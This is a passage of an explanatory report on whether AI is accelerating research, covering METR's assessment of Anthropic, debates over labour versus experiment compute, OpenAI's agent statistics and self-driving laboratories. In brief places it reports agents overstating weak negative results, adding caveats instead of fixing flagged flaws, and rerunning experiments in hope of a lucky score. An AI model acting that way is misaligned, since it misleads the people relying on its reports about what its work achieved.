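Some research has no score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

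The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers failed clearly, with overall grades of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed hypotheses much like those of the human authors, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. When AI reviewers pointed out serious flaws, the agents added caveats to the text but did not change the research. Both runs ended with more than half the money for running the model unspent, so a shortage of thinking time doesn't explain the failure.

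The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two of the investigators, Kapoor and Narayanan, are also known for arguing that AI will change society slowly. However, Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews and logs. They also repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and nearly all the same failures occurred.

Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 also took TasteVal, so newer models don't explain the difference from that test. Opus 4.8 was 0.84 times as efficient as the best human attempts (interval 0.45 to 1.78), which is close to expert level. Fable 5.1 scored about 1.7, though in InnovationEval it gave up on a method known to work. The same model can therefore choose experiments almost as well as an expert, or better, and still do poor research when it has to find its own method or judge its own findings.

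TasteVal also shows the agents' weakness in judging their own results. The best human experts began by measuring how much a score varied when they repeated the same run, and later ignored improvements smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. This did not count against it because a hidden test decided the final score. A company has no hidden test for most of its research, and a team that builds on a lucky result may waste far more compute than it saved by choosing its experiments well.

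Choosing a worthwhile question seems to be another ability. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026), the newest models designed better political-science studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to come up with better questions.

No single number therefore describes how well thinking replaces experiments. When someone has already chosen the problem and results are quick to check, the best AI systems need about half as much chip time as experts. On open-ended problems, current agents often fail for lack of judgement before they run out of compute. These failures reflect a limit on cognitive labour, so they don't support the sceptics' view that chips are the lasting obstacle. If AI judgement improves enough, compute may become the main limit, but none of these tests shows how soon that would happen.

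### Assigning labour and compute at random

AI companies have increased labour and compute together, so separating their effects requires experiments. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill proposed several for Epoch AI in 2025. One would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how much each researcher improved AI software. Randomly varying the amount of labour as well would give an estimate of σ that doesn't depend on what companies chose to buy.

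Such a trial could have four groups of teams: one with ordinary resources, one with ten times the labour, one with ten times the compute, and one with ten times both. The table shows the increase in research speed that the constant-elasticity formula predicts from the extra labour when labour and compute have equal weights.

| σ | Gain from ten times the labour, with ordinary compute | Gain from ten times the labour, with ten times the compute |
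|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 10 times |
| 0.71 | 2.4 times | 4.1 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 2.2 times |

If extra labour helped much more when teams also had extra compute, labour and compute would be complements, which would support the view that experiments set the pace. If extra labour helped as much or more when compute was scarce, σ would be 1 or above, as the view that intelligence sets the pace requires. The answer might also depend on the kind of research. Extra labour might speed up work on data selection but do little for new network designs, which would favour the view that the limit moves from stage to stage.

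The trial could easily distinguish between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. Sceptics and optimists argue about something closer to the difference between 0.71 and 1. Detecting that difference would take many more teams, because results in TasteVal varied enormously from one problem to another. AI agents would make that affordable, since at TasteVal's prices 100 attempts would cost about $28,000 with Opus 5.5 and about $900,000 with human experts.

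Scale is the harder problem, because a cheap trial would use small models and so could not show whether researchers need near-frontier experiments, which is the assumption on which the two estimates differ. Ho and Whitfill also suggested testing how well methods developed on small models work on large ones, but they acknowledged that checking this at the frontier would take as much compute as a frontier training run. Only a few companies have that much, and they would have to divert it from their own research.

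## What the speed-up measured inside AI companies shows

No AI company has published a trial that randomly varies labour and compute. The nearest substitute is the record from two companies whose researchers handed a large part of their work to AI in 2026. An outside evaluator studied Anthropic, and OpenAI published figures about itself.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most detailed outside study of an AI company's research speed. Bot Mutiny's news report on the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), says that METR kept a team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training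 compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

The data also included Anthropic's forecasts for a future model and its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, according to a passage of the assessment quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

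METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the year to October 2026 brought roughly as much progress as two years at the old pace. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the speed-up were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

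The estimate depends on how METR handles the data. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The index covers well-specified tasks with clear answers, so Anthropic's models may not have improved as quickly at messier work.

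The evidence from released models alone is less conclusive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says it was compatible with a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Including unreleased models raised an earlier estimate of the speed-up, which was about 1.7 to 1.9 times, and in Mowshowitz's view ruled out the single-jump explanation. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

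Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. In a public document in August, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The agreement between the two estimates adds only a little confidence, because both used Anthropic's data.

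### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information before publication, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR could publish its broad conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

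METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together, so the missing pages do not necessarily contain proof.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. This is especially hard to check because METR's reasons are redacted. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but it thinks that factors besides AI helped to start it in late 2025.

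METR also foresaw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. Even if METR is right, its forecast is for a company that keeps acquiring chips. It does not show that Anthropic's research could keep accelerating if the supply of chips were fixed, as it is in a software intelligence explosion.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

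If AI doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much. Ajeya Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment and has not seen the redacted parts.

The calculation starts from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. Because the two multiply, their percentage growth rates approximately add up. Suppose that better methods used to supply half of the growth and extra training compute the other half. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for the total to double, since

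½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2

If methods previously supplied two thirds of the growth, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast as before. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable, but uses a range of 2 to 3 because both the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

To convert the speed-up in methods into an increase in labour, Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally in finding better methods, as in the Cobb-Douglas formula with exponents of one half. If experiment compute stays on its old path, the speed of improvement then rises in proportion to the square root of labour. Improving methods 2 to 3 times as fast therefore requires 4 to 9 times the labour.

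Even that much labour would not sustain the new pace, because a company that finds ideas twice as fast also uses up the easy ones twice as fast. Before AI helped much, hiring and extra chips made up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Hiring has not sped up to match, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to hold progress at its new rate. Cotra guesses that, after several months of faster progress, the necessary uplift to labour is now about tenfold, but stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

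A tenfold uplift in this sense means that each researcher thinks, types, reads and talks ten times as fast. Ten times as many researchers would achieve much less. With the exponents Davidson and Houlden used in their model of an intelligence explosion, a company would need about 46 times as many researchers to match a tenfold gain in speed.

Cotra notes that the figure of ten agrees surprisingly well with informal reports from Anthropic's staff of an uplift of about 12 times from internal models. With equal exponents, 12 times the labour would make methods improve about 3.5 times as fast, slightly above Cotra's range before any allowance for harder ideas. The two figures are compatible, but their agreement only weakly supports either.

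### How far to trust the staff's estimate

Researchers are not good at judging how much AI helps them. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions offered too few gradations and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR added that its earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

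People also give different answers depending on what they are asked to estimate. In METR's (2026) survey on the use of AI tools, the median participant reported working three times as fast, but the median estimates of how much more valuable the work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. We would expect this gap if people use some of the saved time for tasks that were not worth doing before. METR saw tentative reasons to doubt that even the smaller gains were as large as participants believed. If Anthropic's staff were thinking of speed when they said 12, the gain in useful research would be smaller.

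A randomised comparison avoids the problem of self-reports. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned each one to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the other group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

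That figure is the gain from a newer model over an older one. Nobody in the pilot worked without AI, so the total uplift from Fable 5 could be well above 1.8. The task also suits AI unusually well, since every attempt can be scored by timing it. The pilot shows that a change of model can save a researcher a lot of time on one kind of problem, but it can't confirm a twelvefold gain across a whole job.

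### Credit for the extra experiments

Cotra's calculation holds experiment compute to its old path. Karthik Tadepalli argues that a sensible company would not have done so. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, starts from a version of the Cobb-Douglas formula that Greenblatt had used in the Redwood Research post on Mythos:

speed of software progress = L^0.55 × E^0.45

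As before, L is cognitive labour and E is experiment compute.

When researchers become more productive, each extra chip also becomes more valuable, because more good ideas are waiting to be tested. If labour becomes K times as productive, the company gains most by also expanding E by a factor of K. This assumes that extra chips cost no more than earlier ones and that twice the progress is worth twice as much.

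If AI made researchers four times as productive and experiment compute stayed the same, progress would be 4^0.55, or 2.1, times as fast. If experiment compute also quadrupled, progress would speed up by a further factor of 4^0.45, or 1.9, making it four times as fast overall. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55 percent of that gain and compute for 45 percent.

Tadepalli applies this division to METR's estimate and concludes that AI caused less than half of Anthropic's acceleration. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that the division splits METR's 80 percent into 44 percent for AI and 36 percent for experiment compute, leaving the remaining 20 percent unexplained.

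METR's published conclusions are consistent with this. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but according to Barlark's summary it did not rule out growth in experiment compute. The difference matters because, as Epoch AI found, final training runs are only a small part of what companies spend on research. METR also saw no coming shortage of experiment compute, and Tadepalli's explanation is that Anthropic can simply add more.

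One of the staff METR interviewed said that people could "spam 10 ideas" and see which succeeded. Another said they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". These remarks suggest that Anthropic was running more experiments, but not necessarily using more compute. Ten small tests can use fewer chips than one large one, and researchers who stop bad runs early can fit more tests onto the same hardware.

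If Tadepalli is right, Cotra's estimate of labour is also too high. The table shows how much more productive research labour would have to be, compared with the old trend, for methods to improve two or three times as fast. Every figure would be higher if the table accounted for ideas becoming harder to find.

| Assumption | Methods improve 2 times as fast | Methods improve 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
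| Equal exponents, experiment compute on its old path | 4 | 9 |
| Exponents of 0.55 and 0.45, experiment compute on its old path | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| σ of about 0.7 with equal weights, experiment compute on its old path | 5.2 | 22 |
| Experiment compute expands as much as labour productivity | 2 | 3 |

The last row does not depend on the exponents or on σ, because doubling both inputs doubles the speed of research in all of these formulas. So the same doubling of progress at Anthropic could reflect an uplift to labour of about 2 or of more than 20, depending mainly on how much experiment compute changed.

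The table also bears on how easily thinking can replace experiments. With equal weights and a σ of 0.5, no amount of extra labour alone could more than double the speed at which methods improve. If Anthropic's methods improved more than twice as fast while its experiment compute stayed on its old path, σ would have to be above 0.5, given equal weights. If the company expanded its experiments along with its labour, we can't infer anything about σ from the speed-up.

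### Where the division could fail

Tadepalli infers the growth in experiment compute from what a well-run company would do, rather than from a measurement of Anthropic's chips. Several of the post's assumptions could be wrong.

Extra chips probably become more expensive as a company uses more of them. Anthropic has to buy them in a tight market or take them from model training and paying customers. If the cost of the next chip doubled each time experiment compute doubled, the formula would attribute about 78 percent of the joint effect to AI and 22 percent to compute. METR's 80 percent would then split into 62 for AI and 18 for compute, so AI would still have caused most of the acceleration. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the joint effect reaches 80 percent only if the cost rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling. If labour and compute are complements, AI's share stays under 75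 percent even if the cost rises fourfold.

Anthropic may also have adjusted slowly. But for that to bring AI's part to 80 percent, the company must have made less than a third of the ideal adjustment. Tadepalli finds that hard to believe, because deciding how to divide chips is one of the main jobs of an AI company's leaders.

But the full adjustment would have been very large. Erdil and Barnett estimate that experiment compute in AI has grown three- to fourfold a year. At that rate, a company that doubled its researchers' productivity and expanded its experiments to match would have needed six to eight times as much experiment compute within a year, or nine to twelve times as much if it tripled productivity. Anthropic might have found some of this compute by moving chips from other uses. A partial adjustment still seems more plausible than a complete one, and would put AI's share somewhere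 between Tadepalli's 44 percent and METR's 80 percent.

Different exponents could also raise AI's share, but probably not enough to restore METR's figure. To bring the share close to 80 percent after a full adjustment, the split between labour and compute would have to be roughly 90 to 10. Companies that spend sensibly would then spend far more on researchers than on research compute. But Epoch AI estimates that staff cost less than research compute, so the true exponent on labour may even be below 0.55.

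The disagreement may be partly about what it means for AI to cause progress. METR might have credited AI with the extra experiments because Anthropic would not have run them without AI. Both figures could then be right. Nearly all of the joint effect would disappear without AI, since there would have been little reason to expand the experiments, but only the part that Tadepalli assigns to compute would disappear without the extra chips. Someone deciding whether to restrict experiment compute needs the figure for the extra chips.

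### A late arrival of reasoning models

Another explanation attributes much less of the acceleration to AI agents. After METR published its assessment, the blogger nostalgebraist compared different companies' records in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024. Scores on the ordinary Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, around the time that companies introduced reasoning models. Developers train these models with large amounts of reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nearly all of that acceleration came from OpenAI's models, which were then in the lead.

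Anthropic's scores did not speed up in 2024, but in late 2025 they too began rising about twice as fast. This change is visible in the public index without any unreleased models. In the public data, each company's pace has doubled only once. If reasoning models had doubled the pace of the field and AI agents had then doubled it again, progress at the frontier should now be about four times as fast as before 2024. nostalgebraist therefore suggests that Anthropic's doubling may be the same gain from reasoning models, arriving a year later.

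The same history could explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes all developers. OpenAI had already sped up during most of METR's baseline period, so including it makes the baseline faster and the later acceleration look smaller.

METR examined Anthropic's figures on reinforcement learning and on training compute in each domain, which nostalgebraist did not have, and still concluded that most of the present acceleration came from AI. It also accepts that other factors were at work in late 2025, when the trend changed. The two accounts conflict only over what has sustained the faster pace since then, and METR's evidence on that point is redacted.

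The next year of scores should help to show whether the break came from a one-time change in training methods or from AI speeding up the research that produces better AI. Nostalgebraist reads the sparse public data as showing that Anthropic's progress follows roughly a straight line on each side of the break. A one-time change would leave the new line straight, while a speed-up that compounds should bend it upwards. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of compounding would lead to superintelligence within a year, so on that extrapolation the bend should be obvious soon. A straight line through 2027 would be strong evidence against a compounding speed-up, though ideas that get harder to find could hide a real contribution from AI.

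### More activity at OpenAI

OpenAI is a useful comparison because its researchers also rely heavily on agents, yet nostalgebraist sees only one acceleration in OpenAI's public scores, in 2024. OpenAI's reports from September and November 2026 describe at length how much work its agents do, with less on what that work achieves.

The best-known figure is that OpenAI runs 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) points out that this measures how long agents run, in eight-hour units. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours finding a better training method. The figure therefore does not mean OpenAI's research is three times as fast.

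Spending has the same weakness as a measure. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, a news article on the November report, gives a figure of up to $23,000 a day for a single researcher's coding agents. Over 250 working days, that would be nearly $6 million. The 90th percentile in September was a little over $7,000, but the two figures may describe different points in the distribution, so comparing them doesn't give a growth rate. They do show that the company considers agents worth a large amount of computing power that it could use for other things, including experiments.

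Success rates are more informative, and they vary widely by type of task. In the November figures that Udinmwen reports, agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs, but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs trained models.

The tasks agents do best may not be the ones that hold research back. An agent that watches a training run frees a researcher to do something else, but the run takes just as long unless the agent catches a fault or stops a hopeless run early. Improving inference code would speed up research more directly, because faster inference lets the same chips run more AI researchers and more reinforcement learning, but agents still usually fail at this task.

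In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This seems hard to reconcile with a 46 percent success rate on tasks of a few hours. Supervision may explain the difference. A person who directs an agent can split up the task, notice a wrong turn and start again, whereas the November figure covers work that agents finished alone. If so, success on the longer projects still depends on people's time.

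OpenAI also reported in September that its researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments. Its November report lists lines of code and experiments as "outputs", alongside scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but only the scores measure progress. The number of experiments can rise because researchers have more good ideas, because each experiment is smaller, or because agents repeat themselves. In Epoch AI's test of invention, agents reran their work hoping for a lucky score, and each rerun would have counted as another experiment.

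OpenAI similarly warns that research has many potential bottlenecks and that overall progress probably won't keep pace with the company's own figures. People at the company still choose the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide when to scale up a system. If agents produce more results that need judging, the people who judge them will have less time for each one. The Anthropic researcher who was short of "ideas & compute" described one limit on thinking and one on experiments, as we would expect if coding were no longer the slowest step.

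The table sets the main figures side by side.

| Measure | Result | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runtime at OpenAI | 3.1 workdays per human workday | Activity |
| Tasks of two to four hours that OpenAI's agents finish alone | 46 percent | Ability on a set of tasks |
| Uplift to researchers, by Anthropic staff's own estimate | About 12 times | Opinion about labour |
| Time to reach a fixed result, Fable 5 against Opus 4.6 | 1.8 times as fast | Labour on one task |
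| Growth of Anthropic's capability index | 1.9 times the earlier rate | Progress on well-specified tasks |

Only the last row concerns a laboratory's overall progress, and it is the best evidence so far that research at an AI company has sped up substantially. The other rows make it plausible that AI is a large part of the reason, but they can't show how large, because extra activity may produce little and researchers who work much faster may still have to wait for chips.

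### The figures that would settle it

The most useful unpublished number is how much Anthropic's experiment compute has grown since October 2025, excluding compute for final training runs and for running AI researchers. If experiment compute stayed on its earlier trend, Tadepalli's objection would fail and Cotra's estimate of a large uplift to labour would look much stronger. If it rose two or three times above the trend, a modest uplift would be enough to explain everything METR measured.

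A dated list of the improvements that Anthropic's researchers found, with the size of each, would help almost as much. Dividing those gains by the compute used in the experiments behind them would give the yield. If AI labour caused most of the speed-up, the yield should have risen well above its earlier trend, because better or faster thinking would have produced more gains from each chip. If the company expanded labour and compute together, the yield should have stayed near that trend while the total gains grew. If reasoning models arrived late at Anthropic, the list should show a few large gains from reinforcement learning around the end of 2025 and little change in the rate of discovery afterwards.

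Tadepalli's division also depends on what a company must give up to run extra experiments. Anthropic presumably knows how long its researchers wait for chips, and which training runs or customers it would have to drop to shorten the wait. Long queues in 2026 would suggest that compute had not kept up with labour. In that case, AI would deserve more of the credit for the progress so far but could add less from here. Short queues would fit METR's forecast that compute will not run short in the coming year.

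The evidence from OpenAI doesn't link the number of experiments to what they found. To judge whether the additional activity was productive, we would need to know what share of experiments led to a lasting improvement and how much compute each experiment used on average.

Anthropic could release some of this without describing any method. Competitors could learn something about its strategy from an index of experiment compute, with October 2025 set at 100, but nothing about how it trains its models. METR could also extend its pilot by adding a group that works without AI, and tasks that take weeks and are not scored automatically. That would replace the staff's guess of 12 with a measurement, but it would not show how much of the speed-up came from chips.

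## How much of laboratory work can be automated?

An AI company can test many of its ideas as soon as it has chips available. In biology, chemistry and materials science, a person or a robot also has to mix, heat or grow something. AI has so far sped up the desk work in these fields far more than the bench work, so their pace increasingly depends on how much of the bench work can be automated.

### More ideas than experiments

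*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) examines how scientists use AI and how it changes their work. The study, by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, draws on about 15 million anonymous interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models and a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. The interactions date from two weeks in April 2026, according to Axios' *Google* (2026), and cover every kind of activity, so Codreanu and colleagues had to pick out the scientific ones.

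In a survey described in Hall's Scientific American article *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, researchers said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. But 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to later stages such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. According to the article, the survey recruited people through online panels and may have attracted frequent users of AI.

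Researchers spend part of the time AI saves them checking its work. Of those who saved time, 46 percent spent more than a quarter of it on checking. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with Codreanu, reports that the share was highest in health and the life sciences. A mathematician can check a proof at a desk, but a biologist may have to make and test a protein to check its predicted function, which adds another experiment to the queue.

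The backlog can grow without laboratories slowing down if AI makes new hypotheses easier to produce. Codreanu told Gamble that the study did not assess the quality of the untested hypotheses, though he suspects that many are worth considering.

Suppose a laboratory can test ten ideas a month, and one in ten works. If AI doubles the number of ideas, the queue gets longer but the laboratory still makes one discovery a month. If AI can also rank the queue well enough that one tested idea in five works, the laboratory makes two discoveries a month with the same equipment. Extra ideas are valuable only to a laboratory that can choose well among them. However, a laboratory could also raise its success rate by asking easier questions, and about half of the researchers said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work.

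Usage records confirm that chatbots help scientists mostly with desk work. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use of ChatGPT. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions. A Korean summary of it, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), reports that researchers used Claude mainly for data analysis and writing, and hardly at all for the fifth of tasks that AI is least able to do, which includes most physical work. They also rarely used it to generate ideas, so some of the growing backlog may come instead from faster analysis of existing data, which raises new questions.

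### An answer in two days

Testing an idea can take much longer than coming up with it. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his team spent most of a decade working out how a family of bacteria spreads antibiotic resistance. In 2024, before the team had published the result, he described the problem to Co-Scientist, an AI agent from Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* reports that within two days the agent returned five possible explanations and ranked the team's own hypothesis first.

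Penadés's team could have saved years by starting with the right hypothesis, but it would still have needed experiments to distinguish it from the other four. Co-Scientist could rank the right hypothesis first but could not show that it was right.

Robin, a similar system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, went further. It proposed existing drugs that might treat dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, then analysed the results of laboratory tests and suggested what to try next. Blekhman notes that Robin did in hours the reading and interpretation that would normally take a team weeks or months. But people carried out the experiments, and the project took about two and a half months from start to finished paper. Robin identified a drug that showed promise in cells, but human trials are still to come.

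Such successes are rare so far. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the list of experimentally confirmed AI discoveries as short. This could be because experiments are the main constraint, or because most AI-generated hypotheses are wrong.

### How a self-driving laboratory works

A self-driving laboratory connects an AI system directly to the equipment. The system proposes a batch of experiments, and software turns each one into instructions for particular machines, such as how much of each liquid to put in each container. Robots carry out the instructions and move the samples to instruments that measure the outcome. The AI system then uses the measurements to choose the next batch.

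The part that chooses experiments need not be a language model. Many laboratories use a statistical program that predicts the result of each possible experiment and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. One common rule gives every candidate the score

score = predicted result + k × uncertainty

where k sets how adventurous the program should be. Suppose that mixture A has a predicted yield of 10, give or take 1, and mixture B has a predicted yield of 8, give or take 5. With k = 1, A scores 11 and B scores 13, so the laboratory tries B, which looks worse but might turn out much better. After each batch, the program updates its predictions and repeats the calculation.

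This kind of program can search only among the ingredients and settings it is given. A language model can also read papers, suggest an ingredient that is not on the list and explain why it might work. But a plausible suggestion may be impossible for the machines to carry out, so the software has to check each experiment before it starts.

Even in a highly automated laboratory, people still do a lot of work. They order supplies, prepare chemicals and cells, load the machines and clear away the waste. They also write the basic procedures that the robots follow. When a machine jams or a result makes no sense, someone has to find out whether the cause is the chemistry or the equipment. The title of Sisson (2026), *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, suggests that graduate students now do some of this work remotely.

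### Thirty-six thousand protein mixtures

OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, built one of the largest such systems. They connected GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in late 2025, to Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston and asked it to make a green fluorescent protein more cheaply. Biologists use this protein as a standard test because its glow shows how much of it there is.

The method, cell-free protein synthesis, uses the contents of broken-open bacteria to make proteins without growing living cells for each test. The mixture contains DNA, salts, sugars, amino acids and many other ingredients, which interact in ways that are hard to predict. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how GPT-5 designed plates with 384 wells, each plate holding 78 different mixtures in four copies. A program rejected designs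 that the laboratory could not carry out. Robotic arms and a track then moved the plates between machines that dispensed the liquids, kept the mixtures warm and measured their glow.

In six months the laboratory tested 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates. The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40 percent less than the previous record of $698. GPT-5 rarely proposed nonsense that got past the checks. Only two of the 480 plates in the six main rounds had fundamental design errors. On one of them, a unit conversion error meant that every well contained only two sugars.

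The reaction itself seems to have accounted for little of the wait. The last three rounds took two months, or about 20 days each, but the mixtures usually needed only 20 hours in the incubator. The other 19 days of an average round must have gone on preparing materials, getting dozens of plates through the machines, analysing results and changing the process. Machine time was sometimes scarce, since plates could stay in the incubator for up to 30 hours when the laboratory was busy.

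Ginkgo's staff also did more than load the robots. Early results varied too much between identical wells, so the staff changed the stock solutions and tested by hand whether the chemicals dissolved and dispensed properly. They also wrote all the machine procedures. GPT-5 suggested more than 20 new ingredients, but people had to buy them, and most of the enzymes it suggested were not for sale. People even carried out the reactions behind the record price by hand, in small tubes that let in more oxygen than the robots' plates.

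Smith and colleagues report that reagents and consumables, rather than staff, account for most of the cost of experiments in autonomous laboratories. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) calls the cost of reagents the limiting factor at the scale of these laboratories. Ingredients that a human team can afford when it tests a few dozen mixtures become too expensive when a robot tests thousands. Cheaper protein synthesis would therefore let similar laboratories run more experiments for the same money.

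It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-5's reasoning. The biggest jump came in the fourth round, when Smith and colleagues gave the model internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record, but they had also just switched to a better DNA template and a better bacterial extract. In some rounds the laboratory ran the designs that another AI system graded highest, and in others it ran valid designs picked at random. Designs with higher grades did not clearly produce better mixtures. The study also did not test how well people or a simpler search program would have done choosing mixtures for the same robots, and other researchers had already improved cell-free synthesis with simpler kinds of machine learning.

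The recipe may also work poorly for other proteins. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the best mixtures on 12 others, only six appeared clearly in a standard test. The project is strong evidence that a language model can keep an automated laboratory doing useful work for months, but weaker evidence that a lack of good thinking had been limiting the laboratory.

### Measuring every half second

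Some self-driving laboratories spend most of their time waiting for reactions to finish. Engineers at North Carolina State University found a way to avoid this wait for quantum dots, tiny crystals that emit different colours of light depending on their size. Their laboratory makes the crystals by pumping chemicals through a narrow tube. In the usual method, the machine sets a recipe, waits up to an hour for the flow to settle and the reaction to finish, and then takes one measurement.

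In *Flow-driven data intensification to accelerate autonomous inorganic materials discovery*, Delgado-Licona and colleagues (2025) describe a laboratory that changes the recipe continuously and measures the liquid every half second as it flows past. A reaction that used to give one measurement after ten seconds now gives 20 in that time. The laboratory collected at least ten times as much data in the same time, with fewer chemicals. Neighbouring measurements resemble each other, so ten times the data probably contains less than ten times the information, but the laboratory's program still needed far fewer attempts to find good recipes.

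Machine time limited this laboratory, and its engineers removed much of the wait by redesigning the experiment. A faster robot or a smarter choice of recipe would not have done the same. The method requires a fast reaction in a liquid and a product that an instrument can identify by its light. Measuring more often does not make a battery age faster or a tumour respond sooner to a drug.

A catalyst project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had trouble with reliability. Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe its system, CRESt, in *A multimodal robotic platform for multi-element electrocatalyst discovery*. CRESt combines a statistical search program, AI models that analyze papers and images, and a robot that mixes and tests materials. Over three months it explored more than 900 chemical compositions and ran about 3,500 electrical tests, or nearly 40 a day. It found an eight-element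 catalyst that gave one type of fuel cell 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium, a precious metal.

At first, the same recipe did not always give the same result, which made it hard for the search program to learn anything. The team added cameras and an AI model that could spot problems such as a slightly misshapen sample or an object that a pipette had knocked out of place. The model suggested causes and remedies, but people still did most of the repairs. Neither more ideas nor more tests would have helped while the measurements were unreliable, because the program would have been learning from faulty results.

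### The dispute over the A-Lab

The A-Lab, an earlier laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, worked quickly, but its results were left in doubt. Its robots weigh and mix powders, heat them in a furnace to make solid compounds, then grind up the product and pass it to an X-ray instrument. Szymanski and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that in 17 days of continuous work the laboratory made 41 of 58 compounds predicted by computer calculations, a rate of more than two a day.

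The laboratory chose its first recipes with programs trained on the scientific literature. When a recipe failed, another program used the results to suggest a better one. Of the 17 compounds the laboratory could not make, 11 failed because the reactions were too slow. The later argument was about the compounds counted as successes.

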